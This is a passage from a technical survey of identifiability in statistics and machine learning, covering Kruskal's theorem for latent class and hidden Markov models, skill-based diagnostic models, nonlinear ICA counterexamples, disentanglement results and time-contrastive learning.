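The left side contains only observable probabilities. Its eigenvalues are the probabilities of $X_3 = w$ in each class. If these all differ, its eigenvectors, scaled to sum to 1, are the distributions of $X_1$ in each class. Time lags separate sources in a similar way, because the matrices at different lags also share the same hidden axes.

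Kruskal's theorem also covers matrices that are not square. It uses the Kruskal rank of a matrix, the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent. The Kruskal rank can be smaller than the ordinary rank. If three classes have the rows (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the ordinary rank is 2, but the Kruskal rank is 1 because two rows are identical.

The theorem states that if the Kruskal ranks $I_1$, $I_2$, $I_3$ of the three matrices satisfy

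$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2,$$

then the three-way table determines the matrices, up to reordering the rows in all three together and rescaling them. Because each row of probabilities sums to 1, the scale is also determined, and with it the class shares $\pi_i$. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) notes that one variable may have fewer levels than there are classes if the other two compensate. With three classes, for instance, two three-valued variables and one yes-or-no variable can reach $3 + 3 + 2 = 8$, which is exactly the bound. Kruskal's original proof was nonconstructive, but Rhodes later recast it in terms of eigenspaces.

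### Two classes and yes-or-no questions

Suppose half of a group of pupils have learned to subtract fractions. The pupils who have learned this answer each question correctly with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.2.

With two questions, the model has five unknowns: the share $\pi$ of pupils with the skill and, for each question, the success rates of pupils with and without it. The data give only three independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four answer patterns sum to 1. Here half the pupils answer each question correctly, and 34% answer both correctly. These numbers also arise if $\pi = \tfrac12$ and the success rates with and without the skill are 0.9 and 0.1 on question 1 and 0.725 and 0.275 on question 2, since $\tfrac12(0.9 \times 0.725 + 0.1 \times 0.275) = 0.34$.

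A third question gives seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the two classes' success rates on question $j$. The covariance between questions $j$ and $k$ is

$$C_{jk} = \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta_j\delta_k,$$

and the average product of all three answers' deviations from their means is $T = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,\delta_1\delta_2\delta_3$. Therefore

$$\frac{T^2}{C_{12}C_{13}C_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\pi)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}, \qquad \delta_1^2 = \frac{C_{12}C_{13}}{C_{23}\,\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

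The first equation gives $\pi$, up to swapping the two classes. In the example, all three covariances are 0.09 and $T = 0$, so $\pi = 0.5$ and $\delta_1 = \sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. With the mean of 0.5, this gives the success rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Each matrix has two different rows and thus Kruskal rank 2. The three ranks sum to 6, which is exactly the bound $2 \times 2 + 2$.

The Kruskal sum is exactly the required 6, so the argument fails if even one question doesn't distinguish the classes. If 60% of each class answers question 3 correctly, then $\delta_3 = 0$, the third matrix has two equal rows, and the sum falls to 5. $C_{13}$, $C_{23}$ and $T$ are all zero, so the formulas give $0/0$. Both the original and the alternative success rates on questions 1 and 2 then fit the data.

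A nearly uninformative question leaves the model identifiable but hard to estimate. With $\delta_3 = 0.05$, the covariance $C_{13}$ is 0.0075, and its standard error in a sample of a thousand pupils is about 0.008. The estimate of $\pi$ would therefore depend on a ratio of quantities that are mostly noise.

### Why the result is generic

The bad values in the example satisfy an equation, such as $\delta_3 = 0$, that holds only on a set of measure zero in the seven-dimensional parameter space. Allman and colleagues show that this is typical. A matrix falls short of a given Kruskal rank only if certain determinants are zero, and these determinants are polynomials in the parameters. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. Finding one parameter value at which the determinants are not zero is therefore enough to prove generic identifiability.

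However, whether a set has measure zero depends on the parameter space. If a statistician fixes every class share at $1/r$, the parameter values that remain possible form a set of measure zero in the full space, so all of them could be exceptions. Allman and colleagues checked this case separately and found that the result still holds for any fixed positive shares.

A model can fail to be identifiable even when the data supply more equations than it has parameters, so counting equations cannot replace the theorem. Goodman described a model with three classes and four yes-or-no variables. It has 14 parameters, and the distribution of the data has 15 free numbers. But the distributions the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values fit the same data.

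### More variables, continuous variables and time series

When there are more than three observed variables, Allman and colleagues group them into three blocks and treat each block as one variable with many values. Three yes-or-no questions, for example, make a single variable with eight values. For $r$ classes and $p$ yes-or-no variables, this shows that the model is generically identifiable if

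$$p \ge 2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil + 1,$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. Eight classes need seven questions, since two blocks of three questions and a single question contribute $8 + 8 + 2 = 18$. Three classes need five, one more than in Goodman's model. Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, cite $2r - 1$ as the tight requirement for the stricter notion of identifiability, which would mean 15 questions for eight classes.

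The same idea works for continuous variables whose distributions have no assumed shape. One variable is not enough, because a single distribution can be split into two in countless ways. Allman and colleagues prove that three variables are enough for any known number of classes, provided that, for each variable, the classes' distributions are linearly independent. They divide each variable's range into intervals, apply Kruskal's theorem to the resulting table and vary the cut points to recover the full distributions. This result is strict, because the exceptional cases are explicit in the theorem. With two classes, the condition means that no two observed variables are independent, which researchers can test. Hall and Zhou had already shown that two variables are not enough even for two classes.

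In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random over time, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. At each step, the state emits one of $\kappa$ symbols. For example, the hidden state might be the phase of a patient's illness and the symbol the symptom recorded that day. Successive symbols are dependent, but given the present state, the past symbols, the present symbol and the future symbols are independent of one another, so these three blocks can serve as the three conditionally independent variables that Kruskal's theorem requires.

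Petrie had proved generic identifiability for these models some forty years before Allman and colleagues, who used the three blocks to find how long a stretch of the series is enough. If there are $r$ hidden states, $2k+1$ consecutive symbols suffice whenever

$$\binom{k+\kappa-1}{\kappa-1} \ge r.$$

With six states and two symbols, $k$ must be 5, so the stretch has 11 symbols. With three symbols, $k = 2$ is enough, and the stretch has five symbols. Kruskal's theorem gives the emission probabilities and the probabilities of whole blocks. Comparing future blocks of length $k$ and $k-1$ then gives the transition probabilities.

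Identifiability fails if the next hidden state does not depend on the present one. The symbols are then independent draws from a single mixture, so they do not determine the emission probabilities, as with the coins in the box.

*Identifiability of Large Phylogenetic Mixtures for Many Phylogenetic Model Structures* (2025) applies the theorem to models in which different parts of a genome evolved along different trees.

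### Several hidden variables at once

A pupil may have or lack each of $K$ skills, which makes $2^K$ classes. Kruskal's theorem can identify these classes, but it does not determine which skills each class has. With three skills, each question has eight success rates, one per class, and there are $8! = 40{,}320$ ways to match the classes to the eight combinations of skills.

Lee and Gu use the pattern of which questions depend on which skills to determine the matching. Earlier theorems often required two or three pure children per skill, meaning questions that depend on that skill alone. Lee and Gu need only two disjoint sets of $K$ questions with a triangular pattern. In each set, one question depends on a single skill, the next on a second skill and possibly the first, the next on a third skill and possibly the first two, and so on. Each skill must also affect at least one question outside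 the two sets. When $K$ is known, these conditions identify which questions depend on which skills.

Identifying the relations among the skills also requires that the questions that depend on one skill do not all depend on another. In Lee and Gu's example of a violation, two skills are independent, 40% of pupils have each, and every question that depends on skill 2 also depends on skill 1. We can therefore reverse the meaning of "has skill 2" among pupils with skill 1 and adjust the success rates to match. The data stay the same, but now 60% of pupils with skill 1 have skill 2, compared with 40% of the others, so the skills are no longer independent. Assuming that skills never lower the chance of a correct answer rules out this reversal.

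The theorem rules out every rival model with the same number of binary skills, including those that violate its conditions, so it is useful to check the conditions on a fitted model. Lee and Gu fitted a model with three skills to data from a well-known fraction subtraction test. The fitted pattern did not have two pure children for every skill, but it met the triangular condition. In simulations with three hidden and eight observed variables, the average number of wrong links between hidden and observed variables, out of 24 possible, fell from 1.90 to 1.48 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000. When one hidden variable had too few observed children, the average stayed at about 4.

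Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, replace the triangular pattern with a weaker one and obtain generic identifiability. In each of the two sets, every skill must have its own question, but that question may also depend on any other skills. They also assume that pupils with all the skills a question requires do better on it than pupils who lack any of them. Their proof first reduces the alternatives to relabellings of the classes, of which there are 40,320 for three skills. The condition on nested questions leaves only the 48 that reorder the skills, exchange "has" and "lacks", or do both. The assumption about success rates rules out the exchanges, leaving the six orders of the skills.

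The data also identify the causal graph among the skills without any experiments, up to graphs that imply the same conditional independences. This assumes that the skills' distribution has no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. For two correlated skills, the data therefore show that they are linked but not which one affects the other.

### Several hidden layers

Hidden variables can also depend on other hidden variables. In *Deep Discrete Encoders*, Lee and Gu (2025) study models with several layers of binary hidden variables. The variables in the top layer are independent, and each variable in a lower hidden layer equals 1 with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the variables in the layer above. The observed data at the bottom may be counts, binary responses or continuous measurements.

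They prove identifiability one layer at a time. A Kruskal-type argument first identifies how the observed data depend on the lowest hidden layer and the joint distribution of that layer. That layer can then be treated as observed data to identify the layer above it, and so on upwards. Strict identifiability holds if each hidden variable has three pure children in the layer below. Generic identifiability doesn't need pure children, but each layer needs enough variables to form two disjoint sets that match the layer above one to one, with at least one variable left over. Each layer must therefore have fewer than half as many variables as the layer below it. With a hundred observed variables, the first hidden layer can have at most 49 variables and the second at most 24.

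These theorems take the number of variables in each layer as given, and identifying the deeper layers requires more assumptions than identifying the first. Lee and Gu point out in their work on causal graphs that if the form of the model is unrestricted, one can remove any hidden variable that has no observed children without changing the distribution of the data. The upper layers are identifiable only because the theorems assume the layered structure and the weighted-sum formula.

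### Classes or a continuum

Kruskal's theorem also excludes explanations with fewer than $r$ classes, but not those with more, because one can always split a class into two with the same response probabilities. The data do not determine the relative sizes of the two. The data alone also cannot show that the hidden variable is discrete. For $p$ yes-or-no questions, a theorem of Carathéodory implies that for any continuous distribution of ability, some mixture of at most $2^p$ classes reproduces the data exactly. For seven questions this bound is 128 classes, far more than the eight for which the results above guarantee generic identifiability.

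This is why the theorems on classes do not conflict with Cui and Xu's finding that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere when the distribution of abilities is unrestricted. Cui and Xu assume a smooth distribution that gives every range of abilities some probability, whereas Allman and colleagues assume a known, finite number of classes. Cui and Xu also show that the data may not determine even the number of abilities. If an extra ability affects the answers weakly enough, a model without it fits exactly as well after a slight change in the distribution of the remaining abilities.

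The ambiguity can be extremely small. In a simulation by Cui and Xu with one ability and six questions, changing the ability distribution could compensate for increasing the ability's effect on all questions by a factor of at most about $1 + 10^{-34}$. With three abilities and the same number of questions, the ambiguity was larger.

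## Why independence alone fails under nonlinear mixing

ICA assumes that the mixing function is a matrix. Images do not arise that way, because sliding an object across a photograph changes the pixels in a manner that no weighted sum of "position" and "size" can reproduce. The natural generalisation is

$$x = f(s),$$

with independent sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and any smooth invertible function $f$. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this model is not identifiable. Hyvärinen, in *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, calls the solution "highly non-unique" when the data have no temporal structure. Non-Gaussian sources make the linear model identifiable, but they do not help here.

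Counting equations suggests why independence is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear. Near any point, a smooth function behaves approximately like its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Independence gives $n(n-1)/2$ equations for this matrix at each point. In the linear case the matrix is the same everywhere, so equations from a second point can determine entries that the first left undetermined. In the nonlinear case the Jacobian changes from point to point, so each new point also adds unknowns. With ten variables, there are 45 equations for 100 unknowns at every point. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja credit this argument to Lin in *Independent Component Analysis* (2001).

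### The Darmois construction

In 1952 Darmois gave a recipe that turns any two continuous variables into independent ones. It needs only the distribution of the data.

1. Replace $x_1$ by $z_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1)$, the share of the data with a smaller first variable. This share is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace $x_2$ by $z_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$, the share with a smaller second variable among data points that have the same $x_1$.

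Among the points with a given $x_1$, $z_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for the same reason that $z_1$ is uniform overall. Since this holds for every value of $x_1$, $z_2$ is independent of $x_1$ and therefore of $z_1$. With more variables, we rank $x_3$ among the points that share $x_1$ and $x_2$, and so on.

Take two correlated Gaussians that come from independent standard Gaussian sources:

$$x_1 = \frac{2s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt5}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{s_1 + 2s_2}{\sqrt5}.$$

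Each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Given $x_1$, the variable $x_2$ is Gaussian with mean $0.8x_1$ and standard deviation 0.6, so the recipe gives

$$z_1 = \Phi(x_1), \qquad z_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_2 - 0.8x_1}{0.6}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt5}\right).$$

The variables $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, and each depends on both sources. A data point with $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0$ is at the 84th percentile of the first source and the 50th of the second, but at the 81st percentile of $z_1$ and the 33rd of $z_2$.

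Linear ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources either, so a fairer test is the pair of uniform sources whose 45-degree mixtures $y_1$ and $y_2$ fill a diamond. Linear ICA recovers those sources. However, for a given $y_1$, the variable $y_2$ is uniform between $-(\sqrt6 - |y_1|)$ and $\sqrt6 - |y_1|$, so

$$z_2 = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{y_2}{\sqrt6 - |y_1|}\right)$$

is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever $y_1$ is. The pair $(y_1, z_2)$ is therefore independent and reproduces the data exactly, although $y_1$ is a mixture of both sources.

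We could have started with $y_2$ instead. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, we could start with almost any function of the data and treat it as an independent component, because the same construction always gives a second component independent of it. We can then apply an increasing function to each component to give it any distribution we like, including that of a true source, so knowing the sources' distributions in advance does not help.

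The recipe also means that no distribution with a density can be evidence against the nonlinear model. For example, linear ICA with two sources cannot produce a uniform distribution over a disc, but nonlinear mixing can, with a point's angle and squared radius as the independent sources.

### Twisting the latent space

Another family of counterexamples changes the latent variables without changing their distribution. Let $s$ be a pair of independent standard Gaussians, and define

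$$m(s) = R\big(\alpha(\lVert s \rVert)\big)\, s,$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is a rotation by the angle $\alpha$, which may depend on the distance $\lVert s\rVert$ from the origin. At each distance the Gaussian spreads its probability evenly around a circle. The map turns each circle by its own angle, and a uniform circle looks the same after any turn, so $m(s)$ has the same distribution as $s$. A model with mixing function $f \circ m^{-1}$ and latent variables $m(s)$ then fits the data exactly as well as the true one.

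Suppose $\alpha$ is a quarter turn per unit of distance from the origin. The latent point (1, 0) moves to (0, 1), and (2, 0) moves to (−2, 0). As the true $s_1$ rises from 0 to 2 with $s_2$ fixed at 0, the rival model's latent point follows a spiral, and both its coordinates change. Factor analysis with two factors leaves one angle undetermined, whereas here the function $\alpha$ is undetermined, and we can apply several twists in succession.

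This failure does not require Gaussian sources. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) describes a construction for sources uniform over a cube, which it credits to Hyvärinen and Pajunen. The construction rotates the points inside a ball by an angle that falls to zero at the ball's surface and leaves the rest of the cube unchanged. Two fits can therefore disagree only inside the ball, so knowing the true source values for every data point outside it would not reveal the disagreement.

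A method can still find the right answer when its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data. In an example from the 2001 textbook, eight non-Gaussian sources passed through a randomly initialised neural network with 30 hidden units, which produced 20 noisy observed variables. Linear ICA recovered the sources with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.7 decibels, but a method that fitted a second network and penalised complicated solutions reached 17.3 decibels. The analysts knew there were eight sources, and the fitted network was of the same general kind as the one that generated the data.

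### Disentanglement

In machine learning, this problem arose in work on disentanglement. Informally, a representation is disentangled if changing one factor behind the data, such as an object's position, changes only one coordinate of the representation. There is no agreed formal definition. In the 2010s the leading methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. An encoder maps each image to a probability distribution over a few latent variables, and a decoder turns latent values back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises latent distributions that differ from a fixed prior, usually independent standard Gaussians. The variants strengthened this penalty or added others to push the latent coordinates towards independence.

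In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that independence alone is not enough to identify latent variables under nonlinear mixing. For two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many one-to-one maps preserve their distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. One such map converts each variable to a standard Gaussian with an increasing function, rotates the Gaussians, and converts the results back with the inverse functions. For example, a point at the 75th percentile of both variables has Gaussian values of 0.67 and 0.67. A 45-degree rotation changes these to 0.95 and 0, which are the 83rd and 50th percentiles.

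Suppose a method uses images alone to find a perfectly disentangled representation of the true factors. The same images could have come from the rotated factors, and the representation is entangled with respect to those. Locatello and colleagues concluded that unsupervised disentanglement needs assumptions about both the model and the data. The model must favour one solution, and the data must be such that this solution is the true one.

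Locatello and colleagues then tested the existing methods in practice. They trained six methods at six penalty strengths on seven sets of images with known factors, using 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent variables. The random seed and penalty strength affected the results more than the choice of method, so one good run is poor evidence that a method works. They also found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another data set.

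Most of the penalties made latent values drawn from the encoder's distribution uncorrelated. However, researchers usually take the mean of that distribution as the representation, and the coordinates of the mean generally became more correlated as the penalty increased. More disentangled representations did not clearly help later learning from fewer examples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and also found systematic differences between the measures of disentanglement.

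The theorem alone does not explain the variation between seeds, since training may also stop at different imperfect solutions. The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, but Locatello and colleagues wrote that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. Whether existing methods already exploit such structure remained open to dispute. Buchholz and colleagues cite work showing that training variational autoencoders favours decoders whose Jacobians have perpendicular columns. They suggest that this bias is useful and say that such methods often recover meaningful factors.

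More recent results also suggest that a simple bias can help a lot. Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders with no independence penalty, then applied linear ICA to the latent variables. Across four data sets, this method averaged 0.65 for modularity, the degree to which each latent coordinate encodes a single true factor. A leading variational method averaged 0.59, and the same autoencoders without ICA averaged 0.39. On the only set of real photographs, which show a robotics setup, a specialised method scored 0.51, against 0.44 for the autoencoders with ICA. Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to select the training settings, so their results do not contradict the earlier finding that selecting good models requires labels.

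### Restricting the mixing function

A twist of the latent space threatens identifiability only if the model permits the resulting mixing function. Restricting the class of mixing functions can therefore restore some identifiability. The table compares six classes, the last two of which do not require independent latent variables.

| Restriction on $f$ | What the data determine | What they leave open |
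|---|---|---|
| Local isometry (preserves lengths along the surface) | Each source, including its unit | Order, signs, shifts; rotations among Gaussian sources |
| Conformal map (preserves angles) | Each source, apart from one unit common to all | As above, and the common unit |
| Perpendicular Jacobian columns (independent mechanism analysis) | The mixing, against continuous changes away from the edges of the latent space | A nonlinear function of each source; possibly quite different solutions |
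| Volume preservation | Some isolated values, if the source distribution is known | Twists that mix the sources |
| Additive decoder | Which coordinate or group of coordinates is which | An invertible function of each coordinate or group |
| Piecewise-affine map with Gaussian-mixture latents | The latent vector up to an invertible affine map | Axes, lengths, angles and origin |

A local isometry $f$ bends the latent space without stretching it, as when we roll up a sheet of paper. Its Jacobian satisfies $Df^\top Df = I$ at every point. If two isometries $f$ and $g$ fit the same data, then $g^{-1} \circ f$ maps one latent space to the other without changing lengths, so it can only be a rotation or reflection followed by a shift. The remaining problem is linear, and ICA solves it if at most one source is Gaussian. The isometry assumption is strong, because a nonlinear isometry needs more observed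 variables than sources. With equal numbers of each, $f$ itself can only be a rotation or reflection followed by a shift.

Images have many more pixels than factors. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a white square that slides across a dark image. A small shift changes the same number of pixels wherever the square starts, so the image changes at a constant rate with position. If the square's size also varies, a shift changes more pixels when the square is larger, so the map from factors to images is no longer an isometry. They show that it is conformal.

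A conformal map stretches the latent space equally in all directions at each point, though the amount may vary from point to point. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that, for two sources and under some further assumptions, conformal mixing leaves only a rotation undetermined. Buchholz and colleagues eliminated this ambiguity for two sources when each ranges over a bounded interval and has a density bounded between two positive constants. They also proved identifiability for three or more sources if at most one is Gaussian.

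Their proof for three or more sources uses Liouville's theorem on conformal maps. In three or more dimensions, a conformal map between spaces of the same dimension is a combination of a rotation or reflection, a rescaling, a shift and possibly an inversion, which sends a point at distance $r$ from some centre to distance $1/r$. If $f$ and $g$ are conformal, so is $g^{-1} \circ f$, so a rival solution $g$ can differ from $f$ only by a map of this kind, which has only a few parameters. The independence of the sources then rules out the inversion.

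Independent mechanism analysis takes from research on causality the idea that separate causes act through separate mechanisms. It requires only that the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian be perpendicular, so each source moves the data in a direction perpendicular to the others, at a rate that may vary. The data cannot determine the spacing of a source's values, because applying an increasing function to a source changes the length of its column but not the column's direction.

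Buchholz and colleagues proved a local form of identifiability for this class. If the mixing function is fixed near the edges of the latent cube, any gradual change in the interior either changes the distribution of the data or breaks the perpendicularity condition. This excludes the twists, but not a different solution that no gradual change would reach. For data uniform over a ball, the radius, latitude and longitude are independent and move the data in perpendicular directions, but we can place the poles anywhere, so the data don't determine latitude and longitude. Buchholz and colleagues regard such rotation-symmetric data as exceptional and conjecture that identifiability typically holds.

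Requiring $f$ to preserve volume ($\det Df = 1$) restricts it very little, because twists preserve volume. For any smooth enough density, Buchholz and colleagues construct a continuous family of alternative solutions, even when the distribution of the sources is known. The most probable source value is still identifiable, since a volume-preserving map sends it to the most probable data point.

**Additive decoders.** An additive decoder builds the image as a sum, $f(s) = f_1(s_1) + f_2(s_2)$, where each term is a whole image. Two objects that never overlap on a black background fit this description. Suppose that another additive decoder fits the data with latent variables $t$, and write $s = v(t)$. The mixed second derivative of the image with respect to $t_1$ and $t_2$ must be zero, which gives

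$$f_1''\,\partial_1 v_1\,\partial_2 v_1 + f_1'\,\partial_1\partial_2 v_1 + f_2''\,\partial_1 v_2\,\partial_2 v_2 + f_2'\,\partial_1\partial_2 v_2 = 0.$$

The derivatives $f_1'$, $f_1''$, $f_2'$ and $f_2''$ are vectors with one entry per pixel. If they are linearly independent, all four coefficients are zero. In particular, $\partial_1 v_1\,\partial_2 v_1 = 0$, so at any point $s_1$ depends on $t_1$ or on $t_2$ but not on both, and the same holds for $s_2$. The argument does not require $s_1$ and $s_2$ to be independent. It fails if a term is linear, because the second derivative of that term is zero. The additive form fails when one object hides part of another. If a term depends on several factors, such as the position and colour of one object, the data determine the group but not the factors within it. Lachapelle and colleagues published a general theorem of this kind in 2023.

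Kivva and colleagues (2022) restricted both the latent distribution and the mixing function. They assumed that the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians with an unknown number of components and that the mixing function is piecewise affine. Such a function divides the latent space into regions and, in each one, multiplies by one matrix and adds one shift, as many neural networks do.

If two models with Gaussian-mixture latents and one-to-one, piecewise affine mixing functions fit the same data, the map between their latent spaces is also piecewise affine. The values of a Gaussian-mixture density in any small region determine it everywhere, so each affine piece must map the whole of one mixture to the whole of the other. Neighbouring pieces agree on their common boundary, so they can differ only by a reflection across it. A reflection would fold the latent space and send two points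 to the same place, so all the pieces are the same affine map. Recovering the individual coordinates requires a further step, such as assuming they are independent and applying linear ICA.

The conclusion depends on the two data distributions being exactly equal. A piecewise-affine function with enough pieces can approximate a smooth twist as closely as we like, so two models can have very different latent variables and almost the same data distribution. Nobody could tell them apart from a finite sample.

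### Mixing functions that are nearly isometric

No real mixing function is likely to be exactly isometric, so it matters whether a small departure from isometry causes only a small error. A map $g$ is bi-Lipschitz with constant $K \ge 1$ if

$$\frac1K\,\lVert a - b\rVert \le \lVert g(a) - g(b)\rVert \le K\,\lVert a-b\rVert$$

for all latent points $a$ and $b$. It is locally bi-Lipschitz if the same limits apply to the lengths of short steps at every point, and a local isometry is the case $K = 1$.

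A twist shows how such a bound limits the ambiguity. Near radius $r$, the twist shears the plane by an amount $r\alpha'(r)$, where $\alpha(r)$ is the angle by which it rotates points at that radius. If two fits can differ only by a map that changes lengths by at most about 5%, this shear can be at most about 0.1. Points at radius 3 can then turn by at most $0.1 \times \ln 6$ radians, or about 10 degrees, relative to those at radius 0.5. Without the bound, the relative turn could be any angle.

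Results in rigidity theory, which studies how solids can deform, generalize this. If the Jacobian of a map is close to some rotation at every point, the map is close to a single rotation and shift. Buchholz and Schölkopf used such results in 2024 to show that nearly isometric mixing determines the sources up to a linear map and a small error. They also showed that linear ICA still works approximately when the data are $As + h(s)$ with a small nonlinear part $h$. Together, these results imply that independent non-Gaussian sources can be approximately recovered under nearly isometric mixing.

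Nelson and colleagues prove a similar theorem for autoencoders. It assumes perfect reconstruction and bi-Lipschitz bounds on both the true mixing function and the learned decoder. These bounds must hold at every point, and the theorem bounds the worst-case error, whereas Buchholz and Schölkopf need the mixing to be nearly isometric only on average and bound the average error. In both cases the error shrinks to zero as the mixing approaches an isometry.

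### Testing the restrictions on real data

The true mixing function is hidden along with the sources, so analysts can't measure its Jacobian on real data. They can measure the Jacobian of a decoder that they have fitted. For independent mechanism analysis with as many observed variables as sources, for example, the quantity

$$\sum_i \ln \lVert \partial_i f\rVert - \ln\lvert\det Df\rvert$$

is zero where the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. Nelson and colleagues note that the local bi-Lipschitz condition is difficult to test empirically, although several popular training techniques push networks towards it.

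Data can still refute some restrictions on the mixing function. An isometry cannot flatten a patch of a sphere, which is why every flat map of the Earth distorts distances. If the data lie on a surface with that kind of curvature, no isometric mixing function can have produced them. This test cannot rule out conformal mixing of two sources, because every smooth surface has conformal coordinates around each of its points. But if none of those coordinates are independent, the data refute the combination of conformal mixing and independent sources.

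A model that passes these tests may still have the wrong sources. If an isometric decoder with independent sources $s$ fits perfectly, a decoder with the sources $m(s)$, for some twist $m$, fits equally well. The isometry assumption rules out the second decoder, but the data provide no evidence against it. Believing the assumption therefore requires outside knowledge of how the sources produce the data.

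Whether a mixing function is an isometry also depends on how we record the data. Squaring every pixel value, or counting the pixels in one half of an image twice, loses no information about the scene but changes the distances between images. An isometry assumption about photographs is thus partly an assumption about the camera and the file format. Researchers can test it directly only when they control the factors, as with rendered images. They change one factor at a time and measure the distance between the resulting images.

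## Observed variation in time, labels, paired samples and interventions

Restricting the mixing function means making an assumption about a map that nobody observes. Another approach requires that map only to be smooth and invertible, and uses information recorded alongside the data, such as the time of each measurement, a label, or a second photograph of the same scene. This information is called the auxiliary variable, written $u$. It helps when it changes the distribution of the sources but not the mixing function.

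### How the unknown Jacobian cancels

Assume that the sources are independent given $u$, and let $g$ be the inverse of the mixing function $f$. The density of the data for a given $u$ is then

$$\log p(x \mid u) = \sum_i \log p_i\big(g_i(x) \mid u\big) + \log\lvert\det Dg(x)\rvert .$$

The last term describes how much the mixing stretches volume near $x$. With a single distribution, a rival solution can always choose another mixing function whose volume term makes up the difference. But this term does not depend on $u$, so it disappears when we subtract the equation for one value of $u$ from the equation for another:

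$$\log \frac{p(x \mid u_1)}{p(x \mid u_0)} = \sum_i \big[\log p_i(s_i \mid u_1) - \log p_i(s_i \mid u_0)\big].$$

The left side depends only on the distribution of the observed data, and the right side is a sum of functions that each depend on one source. Each additional value of $u$ adds another equation for the same sources at the same data point.

Suppose a recording has three segments and two Gaussian sources with mean 0. Both sources have variance 1 in segment 0. Source 1 has variance 4 in segment 1, source 2 has variance 4 in segment 2, and otherwise the variances stay at 1. Then

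$$\log \frac{p(x \mid 1)}{p(x \mid 0)} = \tfrac38 s_1^2 - \ln 2, \qquad \log \frac{p(x \mid 2)}{p(x \mid 0)} = \tfrac38 s_2^2 - \ln 2 .$$

If the data density at a point is 14.6 times as high in segment 1 as in segment 0, then $s_1$ is 3 or −3 at that point, however complicated the mixing function is.

An analyst does not know the variances and must consider rival sources $t_1$ and $t_2$ with other variances. Let $L$ be the matrix of coefficients of $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, with one row for each segment after the first, and let $\tilde L$ be the rival's matrix. Both solutions must give the same density ratios, so

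$$L \begin{pmatrix} s_1^2 \\ s_2^2 \end{pmatrix} = \tilde L \begin{pmatrix} t_1^2 \\ t_2^2 \end{pmatrix} + b$$

for some constant vector $b$. If $L$ is invertible, the true squares are a linear function of the rival's squares, plus a constant. The ambiguity has shrunk from an arbitrary nonlinear map to a matrix, and linear ICA can deal with a matrix. Within any one segment the squares are independent, and they are not Gaussian because they cannot be negative, so only their order and scale remain open.

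The squares also determine the signs, up to one flip per source. The points where $s_1 = 0$ form a surface that divides the data space in two, with $s_1$ positive on one side and negative on the other.

### Too few values, or the wrong ones

Suppose there are only two segments, and both sources are louder in the second. The ratio of the two segments' densities is then constant along ellipses in the latent space. We can slide the points around each ellipse at speeds that leave the distribution in the first segment unchanged. Since the density ratio at each point also stays the same, the distribution in the second segment doesn't change either. The moved points give a different pair of independent sources that fits both segments, and each new source depends on both true ones. A third segment with a different balance of loudness adds a second family of curves. A point could then slide only by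 staying on its curve in both families, which is impossible because two such curves meet only at isolated points.

More segments do not help identify the sources if their variances always change in proportion. If both sources have variance 4 in one segment, 9 in the next and 0.5 in another, every density ratio depends only on $s_1^2 + s_2^2$. The twist from the previous section, which rotates each circle around the origin by its own angle, preserves the distribution in every segment. The matrix $L$ has rank 1 however many segments there are.

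A source that never changes contributes nothing to the ratios. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) shows that the data can still determine the sources that do change. If two or more sources never change, the data don't rule out mixing them with one another.

### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka turned this argument into a training method, which gave the first identifiability proof of its kind with a practical algorithm attached.

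1. Cut the time series into segments and label each data point with the number of its segment.
2. Train a neural network to guess the label from the data point alone. The network computes a vector $h(x)$ with one entry per source and then scores each segment $\tau$ with a weighted sum, $w_\tau^\top h(x) + b_\tau$.
3. Discard the scores and apply linear ICA to $h(x)$.

With segments of equal length, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the score for segment $\tau$ converges to $\log p_\tau(x) - \log p_1(x)$. By the cancellation above, this difference is a weighted sum of functions of the individual sources, such as their squares or absolute values. If the matrix of weights has rank $n$, which requires at least $n+1$ segments, $h(x)$ equals these functions up to an invertible linear map.

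Hyvärinen and Morioka tested the method on 20 artificial sources, mixed by a neural network and divided into segments of 512 time points. The trained network classified the segments more accurately than chance, but its accuracy fell as the mixing network gained layers.

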